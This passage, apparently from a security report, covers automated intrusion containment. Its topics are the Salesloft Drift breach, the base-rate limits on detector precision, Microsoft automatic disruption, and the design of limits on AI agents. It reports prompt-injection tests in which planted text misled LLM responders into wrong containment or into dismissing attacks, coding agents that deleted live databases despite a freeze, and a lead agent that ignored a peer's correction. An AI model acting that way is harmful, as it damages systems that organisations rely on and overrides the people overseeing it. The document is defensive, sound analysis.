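The revocation came 12 days after the theft began and two days after the last theft that Google reported, so it was too late to stop the known thefts, though it may have prevented more. It was also too narrow. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 9 August the intruder also used tokens for Drift Email, another of the chatbot's connections, to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. Salesloft told customers that the problem affected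 only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but Google confirmed the email access on 28 August and revoked those tokens, 19 days after their misuse. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that the intruder might have had access to one mailbox through Drift Email.

Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's first notice asked customers to reconnect without telling them that somebody had stolen tokens. An administrator could easily have taken this for routine maintenance. Yet the intruder was searching the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those credentials, which only the customers could find and replace.

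Issuing replacement tokens was also risky. Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so customers who reconnected on 20 August gave new tokens to a system that investigators hadn't yet cleared. Salesloft reported no sign of further malicious activity at the time, and nobody has reported that the intruder stole the new tokens. Still, revoking the old tokens and waiting to reconnect would have been safer.

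Responders then moved from too narrow a scope to a very wide one. Salesforce disconnected Drift at 04:09 UTC on 28 August and, later that day, every other Salesloft product (Salesforce, 2025). Salesloft's main sales platform had shown no malicious activity, and Mandiant later found evidence only of limited reconnaissance there, but its customers lost their connection to Salesforce for ten days. They could still make calls and send emails, but records of this activity no longer reached Salesforce, updates to customer records stopped in both directions, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable.

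Salesforce restored the platform's connection on 7 September, but the two systems had collected different records while disconnected. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), the company's log of the disruption, shows that its staff had to contact customers and help them reconcile their data before updates could resume. Salesloft closed the entry on 29 October. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites. Some of Drift's other connections took longer to return.

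Drift's customers had a separate token for each connection, which is normally good practice, but this didn't protect them because one company stored all the tokens. Salesloft could revoke every OAuth token centrally by replacing its own client keys, the secrets Drift used to identify itself, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves, inside each service.

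A narrower control, accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses, might have worked earlier. Salesloft published the addresses that genuine Drift traffic came from and told customers to treat any other successful connection as suspect. Of the 20 suspicious addresses on Google's list, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides its users' location. The control would have blocked those connections and left the chatbot running, but it might have failed if the intruder had sent the requests from inside Drift's systems.

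Salesloft described the disconnection of Drift on 28 August as temporary. When Salesforce closed its notice in June 2026, the last update still listed Drift as disabled until further notice. By then Clari + Salesloft, the company formed when Salesloft merged with Clari, had announced that it would gradually retire the chatbot, but it did not link the decision to the breach.

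## How often automatic containment hits the wrong target

Intrusions are so rare compared with ordinary activity that even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation's systems record one million events a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the others. On an average day it flags 9.9 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 1% of its alarms are correct.

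That share is the detector's precision. Catching the last 1% of malicious events would hardly change precision, because nearly all the errors are false alarms on harmless events. In the table, the million events stay the same and only the false-alarm rate changes.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | Wrong alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
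| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 99% |

Precision also depends on how often intruders attack the organisation using the detector. If a detector raises 99 correct alarms for every false one at a frequently attacked company, its precision falls to about 91% at a similar company attacked a tenth as often. If tools like ARTEX make attacks more common, precision will rise even if the detector does not improve.

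In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how many security alerts came from real attacks at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitoring produced 14.4 million alerts, of which only 1,114, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts. At least 49% were "benign triggers", where the alarm worked as designed but the activity was legitimate, such as a scan by security testers the centre had hired. Many security teams don't call benign triggers false positives, but they are false positives for containment because there is no intruder to contain.

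The centre had a system that automatically blocked addresses when an alert matched a pattern its staff trusted. It handled 44.9% of the alerts, and roughly 39% of those (about 17.5% of all alerts) had benign triggers. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up, but not documented, to test the blocking system. These figures count alerts, and a single scanner can cause thousands, so the share of wrongly blocked addresses could be quite different. Blocking a hired tester also does little harm. But the blocking rules were meant to be conservative, and they still often blocked sources the centre had no reason to stop.

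### Combining several alarms

A detector that judges one event at a time is unlikely to achieve a false alarm rate of 1 in 10 million, but two detectors together might. If one wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events, the other wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag the same harmless event only 1 time in 10 million.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this kind of combination on a simulated company of 200 people that produced about 415,000 events a day. Fixed patterns applied to single events found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A system that added up evidence about each person or device and gave less weight to rules that fired often found 63% of the attacks and raised 11 false alarms a day.

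Requiring two signs of an attack before containment helps less when one harmless event can cause both. *SecODD* (2026), which proposes a way to define the conditions in which defensive software may act alone, describes a hypothetical server on which thousands of files suddenly change names. The software classifies this as ransomware and isolates the server, but engineers are moving the files to a new system with their manager's approval. *SecODD* would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment. A known malicious program would be a useful second sign, but a surge in disk activity would add almost no evidence, because the migration causes that too. *SecODD* would also reduce the software's authority whenever it has no access to the schedule of approved changes, which addresses the cause of the mistake more directly.

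### What Microsoft's 99% counts

Microsoft says it keeps the precision of the detectors behind its automatic containment at 99% or higher, measured on data from customers' live systems. At 99% precision, about 20 of every 2,000 containments would be errors. New detectors first run without taking action, and the company then begins a staged release of those that pass.

Microsoft also decides which detections were correct, using machine-learning results, signals from its other products and its own experts. The experts can catch the software's mistakes, but they may not know the customer's systems well. The company's description doesn't mention asking the customer.

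The figure measures the precision of detections, and a correct detection can still lead to action against an employee whose account the intruder never touched. It also doesn't reflect how much disruption a mistake causes, since 20 wrongly isolated laptops count the same as 20 wrongly isolated trading terminals. Precision also excludes intrusions the software missed, so a detector could reach 99% by acting only on the most blatant attacks.

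The figure is also an average across customers, and most of them can't check whether it holds for their own network. Suppose an organisation has had 50 automatic containments and found no mistakes. The chance of that record is 61% if the true precision is 99%, and still 8% if it is 95%. The organisation would need about 300 containments without an error to be 95% confident that the true figure is at least 99%, and a company with a few containments a year would take decades to reach that number.

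### Tests by outsiders

The closest outside test of Microsoft's system found that the system's behaviour changed within two days, though it did not measure precision. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, attacked an eight-machine laboratory network with the automated penetration-testing product of their employer, Horizon3.ai. On 18 May, Microsoft's containment of user accounts blocked 111 of the attacker's actions. On 20 May, in the same laboratory with the same settings, it blocked 991. One containment can block many actions, so the software didn't necessarily make nine times as many decisions. Still, a customer can't rely on the system to behave as it did in a test two days earlier.

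Old alerts also affected what the software did. If the researchers didn't clear the alerts left by one test, the machines kept a high risk rating, and in the next test the software contained accounts and isolated machines before the attack had got far. A company with a backlog of unresolved alerts might see something similar, but would have trouble finding out because customers can't inspect the classifier that makes these decisions. The software also missed accounts that the attacker was using. In the later tests it contained essentially only the account the attacker started from, and left the administrators' accounts alone.

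A Microsoft rule that blocks programs from reading login secrets in the memory of LSASS fired 55 times during the tests, and Prinos and Brush found that most of the programs that set it off were ordinary parts of Windows. An organisation that isolated a machine each time this rule fired would mostly have been responding to normal Windows activity. The result bears on MalwareTech's argument that alarms for credential dumping are almost never wrong, though that argument was about alarms that users set off, and a different detector for the same theft may be far more precise.

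Canale counted wrong containments, but only in simulation. Automatic containment took 16 actions a day, two of them wrong, a precision of 87.5%. With a stricter threshold, it took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrong, a precision of about 91%. These figures are probably too favourable, because the simulated company suffered dozens of attacks a day. If attacks were a hundredth as common and the software still made two mistakes a day, it would make 14 wrong containments for every correct one.

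Software built on language models has a further problem that has little to do with base rates. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to simulated intrusions. The models could search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Every case involved a real intruder, and whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the threat. But in 45% to 82.5% of cases they also took containment action against something harmless. Roughly 70% of their containment actions were correct.

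GPT-5.2 acted earliest of the four models, taking its first containment action about four steps into a 15-step case on average, and it made at least one mistake in 82.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and made mistakes in 45% of cases, but it took no containment action in more than a third of them. The models found the intruder but also acted against bystanders. This type of error matters more than the exact rates, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now well behind the best models available and Barnes had no human responders for comparison.

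*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries? (2026)* describes a simulated security team in which one AI agent worked out which of two VPN gateways an intruder controlled. The lead agent had already contained the other gateway, and it refused to change the target when the first agent objected and named the correct machine. The wrong gateway stayed in the final record. A detector's precision does not measure this kind of mistake.

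### Wrong containments at real organisations

Companies rarely publish their containment mistakes, so public records are limited and overrepresent errors that hit many organisations at once. In the best-documented recent case, users of Microsoft's Entra ID were locked out of their accounts over a weekend in April 2025.

According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft said it had been storing some users' refresh tokens in its logs by mistake. It corrected this and cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but the cancellation set off alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had misused the tokens. Many administrators instead blamed MACE Credential Revocation, a feature Microsoft was introducing that weekend to act on reports of leaked credentials. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users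 out of their accounts* reported that some of the affected accounts had passwords their owners used nowhere else, which made a leak unlikely.

Microsoft's explanation may not cover every case, because one lockout happened a day before the period Microsoft gave. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) traces that lockout through the audit log. The new feature appeared in the organisation's system at 05:00 on 19 April and cancelled the author's refresh tokens less than a minute later.

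A fault at the supplier produced false alarms at many customers on the same weekend. Each customer saw a few blocked accounts and had to work out alone whether an intruder had stolen the passwords to those accounts.

Analysts can mistake even correct containment for an attack. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an organisation where an employee entered a password on a fake website in spring 2025. Within minutes, Microsoft's software disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise the software had done this and thought the intruder was spreading. They called in the heads of security, although the incident was already under control.

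### How sure the software should be

How many mistakes are tolerable depends on what they cost. Let *p* be the probability that an intruder controls the target, *L* the extra loss from waiting for a person if that is true, and *C* the cost of containing the target if it's false. As in the earlier comparison of laptops and login servers, acting at once is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

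*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

This threshold leaves out the harm from disconnecting a machine that really is compromised, on the assumption that staff would have to disconnect it soon anyway.

All the amounts in the table below are invented. A successful attack costs £4 million. With staff on duty, a person takes 20 minutes to approve containment, and there is a 5% chance that the intruder does the damage in that time, so *L* is £200,000. At night the wait is much longer and the chance is 40%, so *L* is £1.6 million.

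| Action | *C* | *L* | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop, staff on duty | £2,000 | £200,000 | 1% |
| Isolate the payment system, staff on duty | £2 million | £200,000 | 91% |
| Isolate the payment system, at night | £2 million | £1.6 million | 56% |
| Block only remote logins from the payment system, staff on duty | £50,000 | £200,000 | 20% |

A single confidence threshold for the whole organisation will therefore be too high for most machines and too low for a few. For those few, a narrower action may be better, as in the last row. If it would stop the intruder equally well, it is worth taking on much weaker evidence because it does less harm when the target is wrong. If it would stop the intruder only half the time, *L* effectively halves and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

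The software would meet even the 91% threshold for isolating the payment system if its precision there were 99%. But Microsoft applies automatic isolation to workstations, and precision measured on thousands of fairly similar laptops may not carry over to an unusual server. At the 87.5% precision in Canale's simulation, the software would not meet the threshold.

The software's confidence score also may not be a probability. Canale found that scores from one of the better detection systems ranked alarms usefully but were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 didn't mean a 90% chance of an attack. A small language model trained for the task gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. To use the formula, an organisation has to count how many past alarms with each score were real.

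### Mistakes that arrive together

The detector at the start of this section has a precision of 1%, which almost meets the threshold for laptops. If each of its alarms concerned a different laptop, it would each day prevent losses of about £1.98 million and wrongly isolate laptops at a cost of £2 million. By the formula, the company should be nearly indifferent to having 1,000 laptops isolated every day.

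The £2,000 figure applies only when one employee loses the use of a laptop while everyone else keeps working. If 1,000 machines are contained at once and the service desk can release 30 an hour, the last employee waits about 33 hours. Colleagues can't cover for each other either, so whole departments stop. At the same precision, 20 errors in a year of 2,000 containments are a nuisance if they are spread out, but could close a hospital ward if they all happen on one morning.

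Errors tend to occur together, since a detector that misjudges a new version of an accounting program will misjudge it on every computer that installs it. The Entra lockouts spread across customers in this way, and the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage came from a faulty update that reached machines worldwide. Capping the number of automatic actions limits the damage from repeated errors, but the formula can't be used to set the cap because it considers one target at a time.

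The cost of a mistaken containment is also uncertain, because few organisations know what an hour without a particular server costs them and because the length of the containment varies. Appel reports that Microsoft's containment of a user lifts automatically after 12 hours unless staff undo it sooner. An employee wrongly blocked at eight in the morning could lose ten minutes or the whole working day, depending on whether staff review the block.

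*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an AI system that recommends containment, lists engineers eventually abandoning the tool as one consequence of false positives. If a company switches the software off after one embarrassing mistake, the harm from that mistake includes every later attack the software would have stopped.

Uncertainty matters most near the threshold. Isolating the laptop is still worthwhile at *p* = 50% even if its true cost is £100,000, but the decision for the payment system at *p* = 90% changes if *L* is £250,000 instead of £200,000.

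### Containment that an attacker provokes

The formula assumes that attackers want to avoid setting off the alarm, which may not be true of an attacker who wants to cause an outage. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes attackers who deliberately act suspiciously so that automatic software shuts an organisation out of its own systems.

For the study, published by the security training organisation SANS Institute, Enriquez built a network with 18 user accounts protected by Microsoft's software and imitated an intruder working through several of them. CSO Online reports that the software disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, which left nobody able to manage the network. This was a single test in a small laboratory, with far fewer accounts than a company has, so it doesn't establish how often the method would work elsewhere. The attacker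 also needs some access first, and an intruder who can act through many accounts could do other serious damage.

Provoked containment is a separate problem. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, warned that it can lock out the administrators who would otherwise respond. It also hardly shows up in precision figures. Somebody really was misusing accounts in the laboratory, so a reviewer could reasonably count the detections as correct. Requiring greater confidence before containment doesn't help either, because the attacker is trying to produce high-confidence detections.

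It helps to limit what a correct alarm can trigger. Enriquez calls for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, and for constraints on the whole system. An organisation could, for example, exempt an emergency administrator account from automatic action, store its credentials offline and alert several people whenever anyone uses it. However, an intruder who obtained that account would also be safe from automatic containment.

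Microsoft declined to comment on the study to CSO Online. It recommended leaving automatic disruption on and making targeted exclusions where operations require them, though its own documentation advises against exclusions.

### Misleading text and language models

The six agencies' warning about instructions hidden in emails also applies to file names and log entries. Instructions hidden there can cause a model that investigates alarms to target an uncompromised machine or classify an intrusion as harmless.

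Barnes tested the first possibility by planting misleading text in the simulated evidence. Obvious attempts to override the model's instructions rarely worked. Text that fitted naturally into the case was more effective, and all four models acted on details from it in 15% to 25% of cases.

Canale tested the second with an automated attacker that saw only the model's verdict and could rewrite its text and try again. Of the attacks it had not already dismissed, a small Gemini model dismissed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight. The larger Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure. Plausible excuses worked better than commands, and they are hard to filter because honest employees also write plausible explanations for unusual work.

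A sounder defence is to make the decision depend on records the attacker can't write. Before isolating a machine, the software can require confirmation from a protected source, such as the identity provider's own login records. In the models Barnes tested, only 38% to 54% of containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target.

Fixed rules can also limit which cases the model may influence. In Canale's complete system, the most serious alarms went straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only if it was highly confident. The automated attacker then tried to hide seven attacks that still depended on the model's verdict, but failed to hide any of them from the analysts. Seven attacks is a small sample, and these rules protected against wrongly dismissed alarms. To protect against wrong containment, fixed rules would have to check the target itself, whatever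 reason the model gives for choosing it.

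## Building and enforcing limits on automatic action

After choosing an action, software can run several checks before carrying it out, including a fixed check on the target. Together, these checks turn a manager's general permission, such as "isolate infected build servers", into rules a program can follow when no one is available to ask.

### The decision procedure

A complete procedure has eight steps:

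1. Identify the exact target, such as one machine or one token, from records the intruder can't write.
2. Look up what depends on it.
3. Compare the action and the target with a list that an accountable person has approved.
4. Simulate the effect.
5. Count the similar actions already taken, and stop at the cap.
6. Act, with an expiry time.
7. Verify that the action worked and that other services still do.
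8. Undo the action if it did harm, or call a person if the result is unclear.

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a public set of example rules for AI agents and SOAR playbooks, covers most of these steps. Software can isolate a machine only if there is a high-confidence alarm and a file with a "malicious" count above ten in Google's threat-intelligence service. The machine must not be on a do-not-isolate list, and its agent must be responding. If the inventory marks it as a production or high-value machine, an analyst has to approve. Afterwards, the software checks the isolation status reported by the agent, and a test machine tries to connect to the isolated one. The connection attempt is the better test because the reported status can be wrong.

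Conditions like these are hard to write precisely. The isolation playbook requires all its conditions to hold but joins the last one with "AND/OR", so two programmers could build different systems from it. None of the three example playbooks sets an expiry for its action, but they do call for regular reviews and for an immediate review after any automatic action that causes unintended harm.

Looking up dependants takes more than a list of connections. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. Before each repair, the software estimates which services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong, whether spare equipment can take over from the target, and whether other work in progress would increase the harm. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the repair and calls an engineer.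 The check on other work is easy to forget, but isolating one of two name servers is fairly safe only if nobody has already taken the other one down for maintenance.

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help, and that it makes unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which has visibly affected customers. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group and doesn't give the counts behind these percentages. An intruder, unlike a broken router, may try to evade or provoke the software, so the figures may not apply to intrusions.

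### Limits in permissions as well as instructions

An organisation can write "never isolate a domain controller" in an AI agent's instructions. The agent will usually comply, but it may misread the instruction or follow text that an intruder has planted. If its account can isolate any machine, nothing else stops it from isolating a domain controller. The instruction does not reduce the agent's blast radius, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines by what the agent can reach with its credentials, network routes and tools before it needs a new authorisation.

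*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 accident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from live data, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

In April 2026 another agent wiped a startup's live database and its backups in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting company's interface let a single request delete a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on that volume. The agent also had access to a token with broad permissions. Neither agent was doing security work, but an agent that contains intrusions needs powerful credentials too. Limiting permissions also protects against ordinary mistakes in a fixed script, such as a search that returns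 every server when it should return one.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, works out how to enforce limits on agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, assuming an attacker fully controls the agent. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions cover the type of action and the type of object. They can let an account change how many copies of a service run, but they can't allow a cut from ten copies to eight while forbidding a cut to zero, which would shut the service down. A second kind of rule can make this distinction because it applies to the contents of each command. The Kubernetes server that receives the commands enforces this rule, so it still applies if an intruder steals the agent's token and sends commands directly. Similarly, isolating one laptop and isolating a group called "all devices" may be the same containment command with different targets.

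In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can't reach the cluster directly. It sends requests to a gateway, which checks them and passes them to separate tool servers that hold the credentials. The rule in the cluster therefore has to cover the tool servers' accounts as well as the agent's. The full architecture provides for this, but the paper's sample rule covers only the agents' accounts. Anyone who copied that rule alone would leave requests sent through the tool servers with no protection except the gateway. The paper reports no tests of the design.

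In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies recommend checking an agent's authority at every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date. They also recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs that record their actions.

Some security consoles may offer only a single permission that lets an account isolate any machine. In that case, the organisation can put its own small program in front of the console. Only this program holds the console's credential, and it refuses any request outside the limits. This makes it a valuable target, so it needs to run where neither the agent nor an intruder on an ordinary server can alter it.

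Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) call such a boundary a "verification wall" in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents that run networks and IT systems. They caution that even a faultless checker guarantees only the properties somebody wrote into it, and can still go wrong if its information is out of date, as when an inventory lists a login server as a workstation.

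### Who sets the limits and when they end

Ghanem calls a set of pre-authorised limits an "action envelope", and requires every action inside it to be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The software takes these actions alone, while people audit a sample afterwards and can stop the software at any moment. Actions outside the envelope must wait for approval even when they are urgent, so the organisation accepts that some attacks will succeed.

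How far software may act on its own depends on five things: the harm if the action is wrong, how quickly staff can undo it, whether a competent person would have enough time to respond, whether something independent of the software can check the result, and whether an attacker can shape the evidence. Under Ghanem's rules, software may block a source on its own if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a production machine on its own only if automatic restoration exists and staff have tested it. If the result is hard to check and an attacker can influence the evidence, the software may only advise. Only people may change these limits.

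The definition of the envelope and the rules don't quite agree on reversibility. The definition requires it, but in urgent cases the rules accept an independent check instead. Deleting a file that exactly matches known ransomware is permanent but easy to check, so in an urgent case the rules would allow it even though the definition would not. The definition is the better guide for containment, since moving the file to a recoverable quarantine stops the ransomware nearly as well. Ghanem's framework is a reasoned proposal without experimental support, and it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high or low.

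An organisation also needs a record of what it has approved. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table with one row for each security task in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

Each row records five decisions. The table below shows an example row for a fictional software company with 12 build servers, the machines that turn programmers' code into finished products.

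| Decision | Entry for isolating build servers |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The software may isolate one server at a time, for one hour each, and no more than three in any 60 minutes |
| Accountable person | Head of platform engineering |
| Gate | The on-call engineer must approve a fourth isolation, and can release any server |
| Residual risk | Three servers wrongly offline at once; the other nine can handle a night's work |
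| Reevaluation trigger | Two wrong isolations in a quarter, or a new version of the AI model; the row expires on 31 March 2027 |

In a summary for SANS, Zeltser describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, "manual", a person does everything. The AI makes recommendations at "advisory", acts after approval at "supervised", acts within set limits at "conditional", and acts alone with later audits at "independent". "Conditional" is the first level at which the AI can act without approval each time, and Zeltser considers the step up to it the largest.

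The level applies to a kind of action, and one task can involve several kinds. An AI that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes freely but need approval for each deletion. If it instead moves messages to a quarantine, where an administrator can restore them, the organisation can let it handle routine removals without approval.

The row's expiry date is separate from the one-hour expiry of each isolation. It forces somebody to renew the permission, but only if the software loses the permission on that date. Zeltser wants the tools' own settings to enforce each row, with a manual check where they can't. One way to enforce the expiry date is to give the software's credential the same one. The company then needs a reminder well in advance, or automatic containment could stop working during an attack.

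### What two tests measured

Bilal and colleagues drew on 185 works and found fairly strong evidence for AI agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change systems. Two 2026 systems fit this pattern.

*SENTINEL-RL*, from Indiana University, uses a trained policy to examine a map of recent logins and pick the next step of an investigation, and a language model to write the explanation for the analyst. A fixed rule stops the policy from reaching a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources.

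The designers of *SENTINEL-RL* tested it on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days, 12,425 users and 17,684 computers and include attacks by a test team. On the final eight days, which were kept out of training, the system had 91% precision and found 87% of the labelled attack events. The designers compare it with another detector, LMDetect, whose reported results on the same dataset were 86% precision and 99% of attacks found, so *SENTINEL-RL* raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

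These figures measure detection. The policy could deliver a verdict or make four kinds of enquiry, such as querying the endpoint agents, but it never isolated anything. A recommendation took a median of 6.33 seconds, including 3.78 seconds to write the explanation. The paper's abstract includes human approval in that time, but the paper's breakdown of the time has no approval step. The alarm that starts the process requires 25 logins from one machine within ten seconds, so an intruder who logs in more slowly wouldn't set it off.

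The design includes a simulated copy of the network for trying out containment, a script to undo each action and three tiers of authority, but the paper reports no tests of them. The tiers are also inconsistent. In one passage, any change to infrastructure needs a person's click, but in another, reversible containment runs automatically once a second language model has checked the reasoning. The paper treats disconnecting a machine as irreversible, whereas Ghanem would let software do it alone if staff had tested restoration.

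In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested GuardedAct, a system that limits automatic repairs, in operation, but on service failures rather than intrusions. They ran a sample social network on 30 Kubernetes pods and caused five kinds of fault 100 times each, including a memory leak, an overloaded processor and a wrong setting. A language model could propose five kinds of repair: restarting a service, draining work from it, shifting its traffic elsewhere, limiting its requests or restoring an earlier configuration. GuardedAct tried each proposal in a simulated copy of the system and scored it, then either carried it out or sent it to a person.

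| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64% | 25.6% | 59.6 seconds | None |
| Fixed rules | 66% | 19.8% | 60.0 seconds | None |
| Model limited to five kinds of repair | 78% | 14.2% | 52.6 seconds | None |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 seconds | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in harm came from restricting the model to five kinds of repair, a limit that is far simpler to build than a simulation. The simulation and the scoring cut the remaining harm by almost two-thirds and added about eight seconds per action.

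They also sent 35% of actions to a person. Cai and colleagues don't report how long the reviewers took. The average recovery time was 61.4 seconds, which leaves a person little time to read a case, so they probably excluded review time from the average or assumed review was almost instant. If no reviewer is on duty at night, about a third of the repairs could be delayed until morning.

The test used one application, and GuardedAct assumes its map of dependencies is complete. If the diagnosis points to the wrong service but the repair looks harmless in simulation, the system will still make the repair. The simulation replays the last five minutes of normal measurements, which is reasonable for a memory leak. But an intruder may respond to containment by moving to another machine, and a replay can't predict that.

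### Scoring an action

GuardedAct decides which actions run automatically with a score called rollback confidence:

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max)(1 − *r*)

*B* is the action's blast radius. For every service within three steps of the target, the simulation estimates the share of the simulated period in which the service would run much more slowly or produce many more errors. *B* is the sum of these shares, with busier services given more weight. *B*max is the largest *B* among all the actions proposed in the same incident. The last term, *r*, is a rating from 0 to 1 of how easily staff can undo that type of action, and Cai and colleagues set it from 30 past recoveries. By default, an action runs automatically if *RC* is at least 0.6.

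A restart has an *r* of 0.1. If its blast radius is half the largest in the incident, *RC* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and a person has to review it. Restoring an earlier configuration has an *r* of 0.9, so with the same blast radius it scores 0.95 and runs. In general, an action runs if *B* is no more than 0.4 / (1 − *r*) of *B*max, which gives these limits:

| Repair | *r* | Largest share of *B*max that still runs automatically |
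|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% |
| Limit requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Restore earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any |

For the widest action in an incident, *B* equals *B*max, so its score is *r*. Restoring a configuration therefore scores at least 0.9 and always runs automatically, however many services it disrupts. Even at a threshold of 0.9, the highest that Cai and colleagues tried, the widest configuration change would still have run automatically, although the system sent 80% of actions to a person.

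A high *r* also gives little protection against harm that continues after the action ends. When Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's platform, for example, the two systems' records no longer matched.

The other weakness is that *B*max depends on what else the model proposes. If it proposes only a restart with a *B* of 4, *B*max is also 4, the score is 0.1, and a person decides. If it also proposes something absurd with a *B* of 10, the restart's score rises to 0.64 and it runs automatically, although its effects are the same. A faulty or manipulated model could therefore cause a harmful action to run automatically by proposing a worse one alongside it. A restart that affects almost nobody, meanwhile, has to wait for a person if it is the only proposal.

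An absolute cap fixes both of the problems that let large actions through. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes giving each resource a fixed blast-radius value between 0 and 1 and each agent a total budget. An action can run only if its value fits within the remaining budget. If the budget is 1 and each server counts for 0.3, the agent can isolate three servers. That leaves 0.1, so it can't isolate a fourth, whatever else it proposes.

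The system subtracts the amount an action uses from the remaining limit before the action runs, in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise two processes could both check the limit, find room for one more isolation, and go ahead. An agent that passes part of its task to another agent can't pass on more authority than it has left.

Neither the score nor the budget accounts for the chance that the alarm is false, so the software must still meet the cost threshold before taking any action.

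### Caps, expiry and automatic halts

A cap on the rate of actions doesn't by itself limit how many are in force at once. If the software can isolate three servers an hour and each isolation lasts five hours, 15 servers can be offline together. With one-hour isolations the maximum is three. A counter that resets at the start of each hour would let the software isolate three servers at 02:58 and three more at 03:01, so the invented company counts over any 60 minutes instead. Malik's system limits both the frequency of actions and the number of devices affected at the same time.

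The right cap depends on how many machines the organisation can do without at once, so the company in the example counted how many build servers it needs at night. However, an intruder who knows the cap could set off alarms on three unimportant servers to use it up, then attack a fourth. Separate caps for different groups of machines make this harder. The software should also page somebody immediately when it reaches a cap, because either an attack is spreading or the software is making repeated mistakes.

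Some designs halt the software before it reaches a cap. Malik's system stops acting on its own for a type of incident if too many of its repairs of that type fail, and only gives advice if failures rise across all types. Bilal and colleagues would also stop an agent when required evidence is missing or observations keep contradicting each other.

Podala Narasimha adds a rule to stop when an action doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. This rule suits repairs better than containment, because malicious code on an isolated server may keep setting off alarms there. A containment system could instead check whether the intruder's activity has stopped on the rest of the network.

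Halting automatic action should prevent new actions without undoing those already in force. If it also released every isolated machine, staff responding to one false alarm could reconnect several infected machines. Releasing machines should therefore be a separate command.

People also need a way to stop the software from outside. Podala Narasimha's switch cancels the agent's credentials, shuts down its program, cuts its network access and ends its sessions in one action that staff have rehearsed. An intruder might also try to use it, so the company should restrict access to the switch and alert several people whenever somebody uses it.

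### A stolen token at 02:10

The invented company lets its software take three actions at night. The software can isolate a build server under the conditions in the matrix row, revoke one build server's token, and block an outside address for 24 hours if no other machine has contacted it in the past month. Each server has its own token for fetching code and uploading finished products.

At 02:10 somebody uses server 7's token from an unfamiliar address to download source code. Meanwhile, the endpoint agent on server 7 reports that an unknown program has read the token and is sending data to another outside address.

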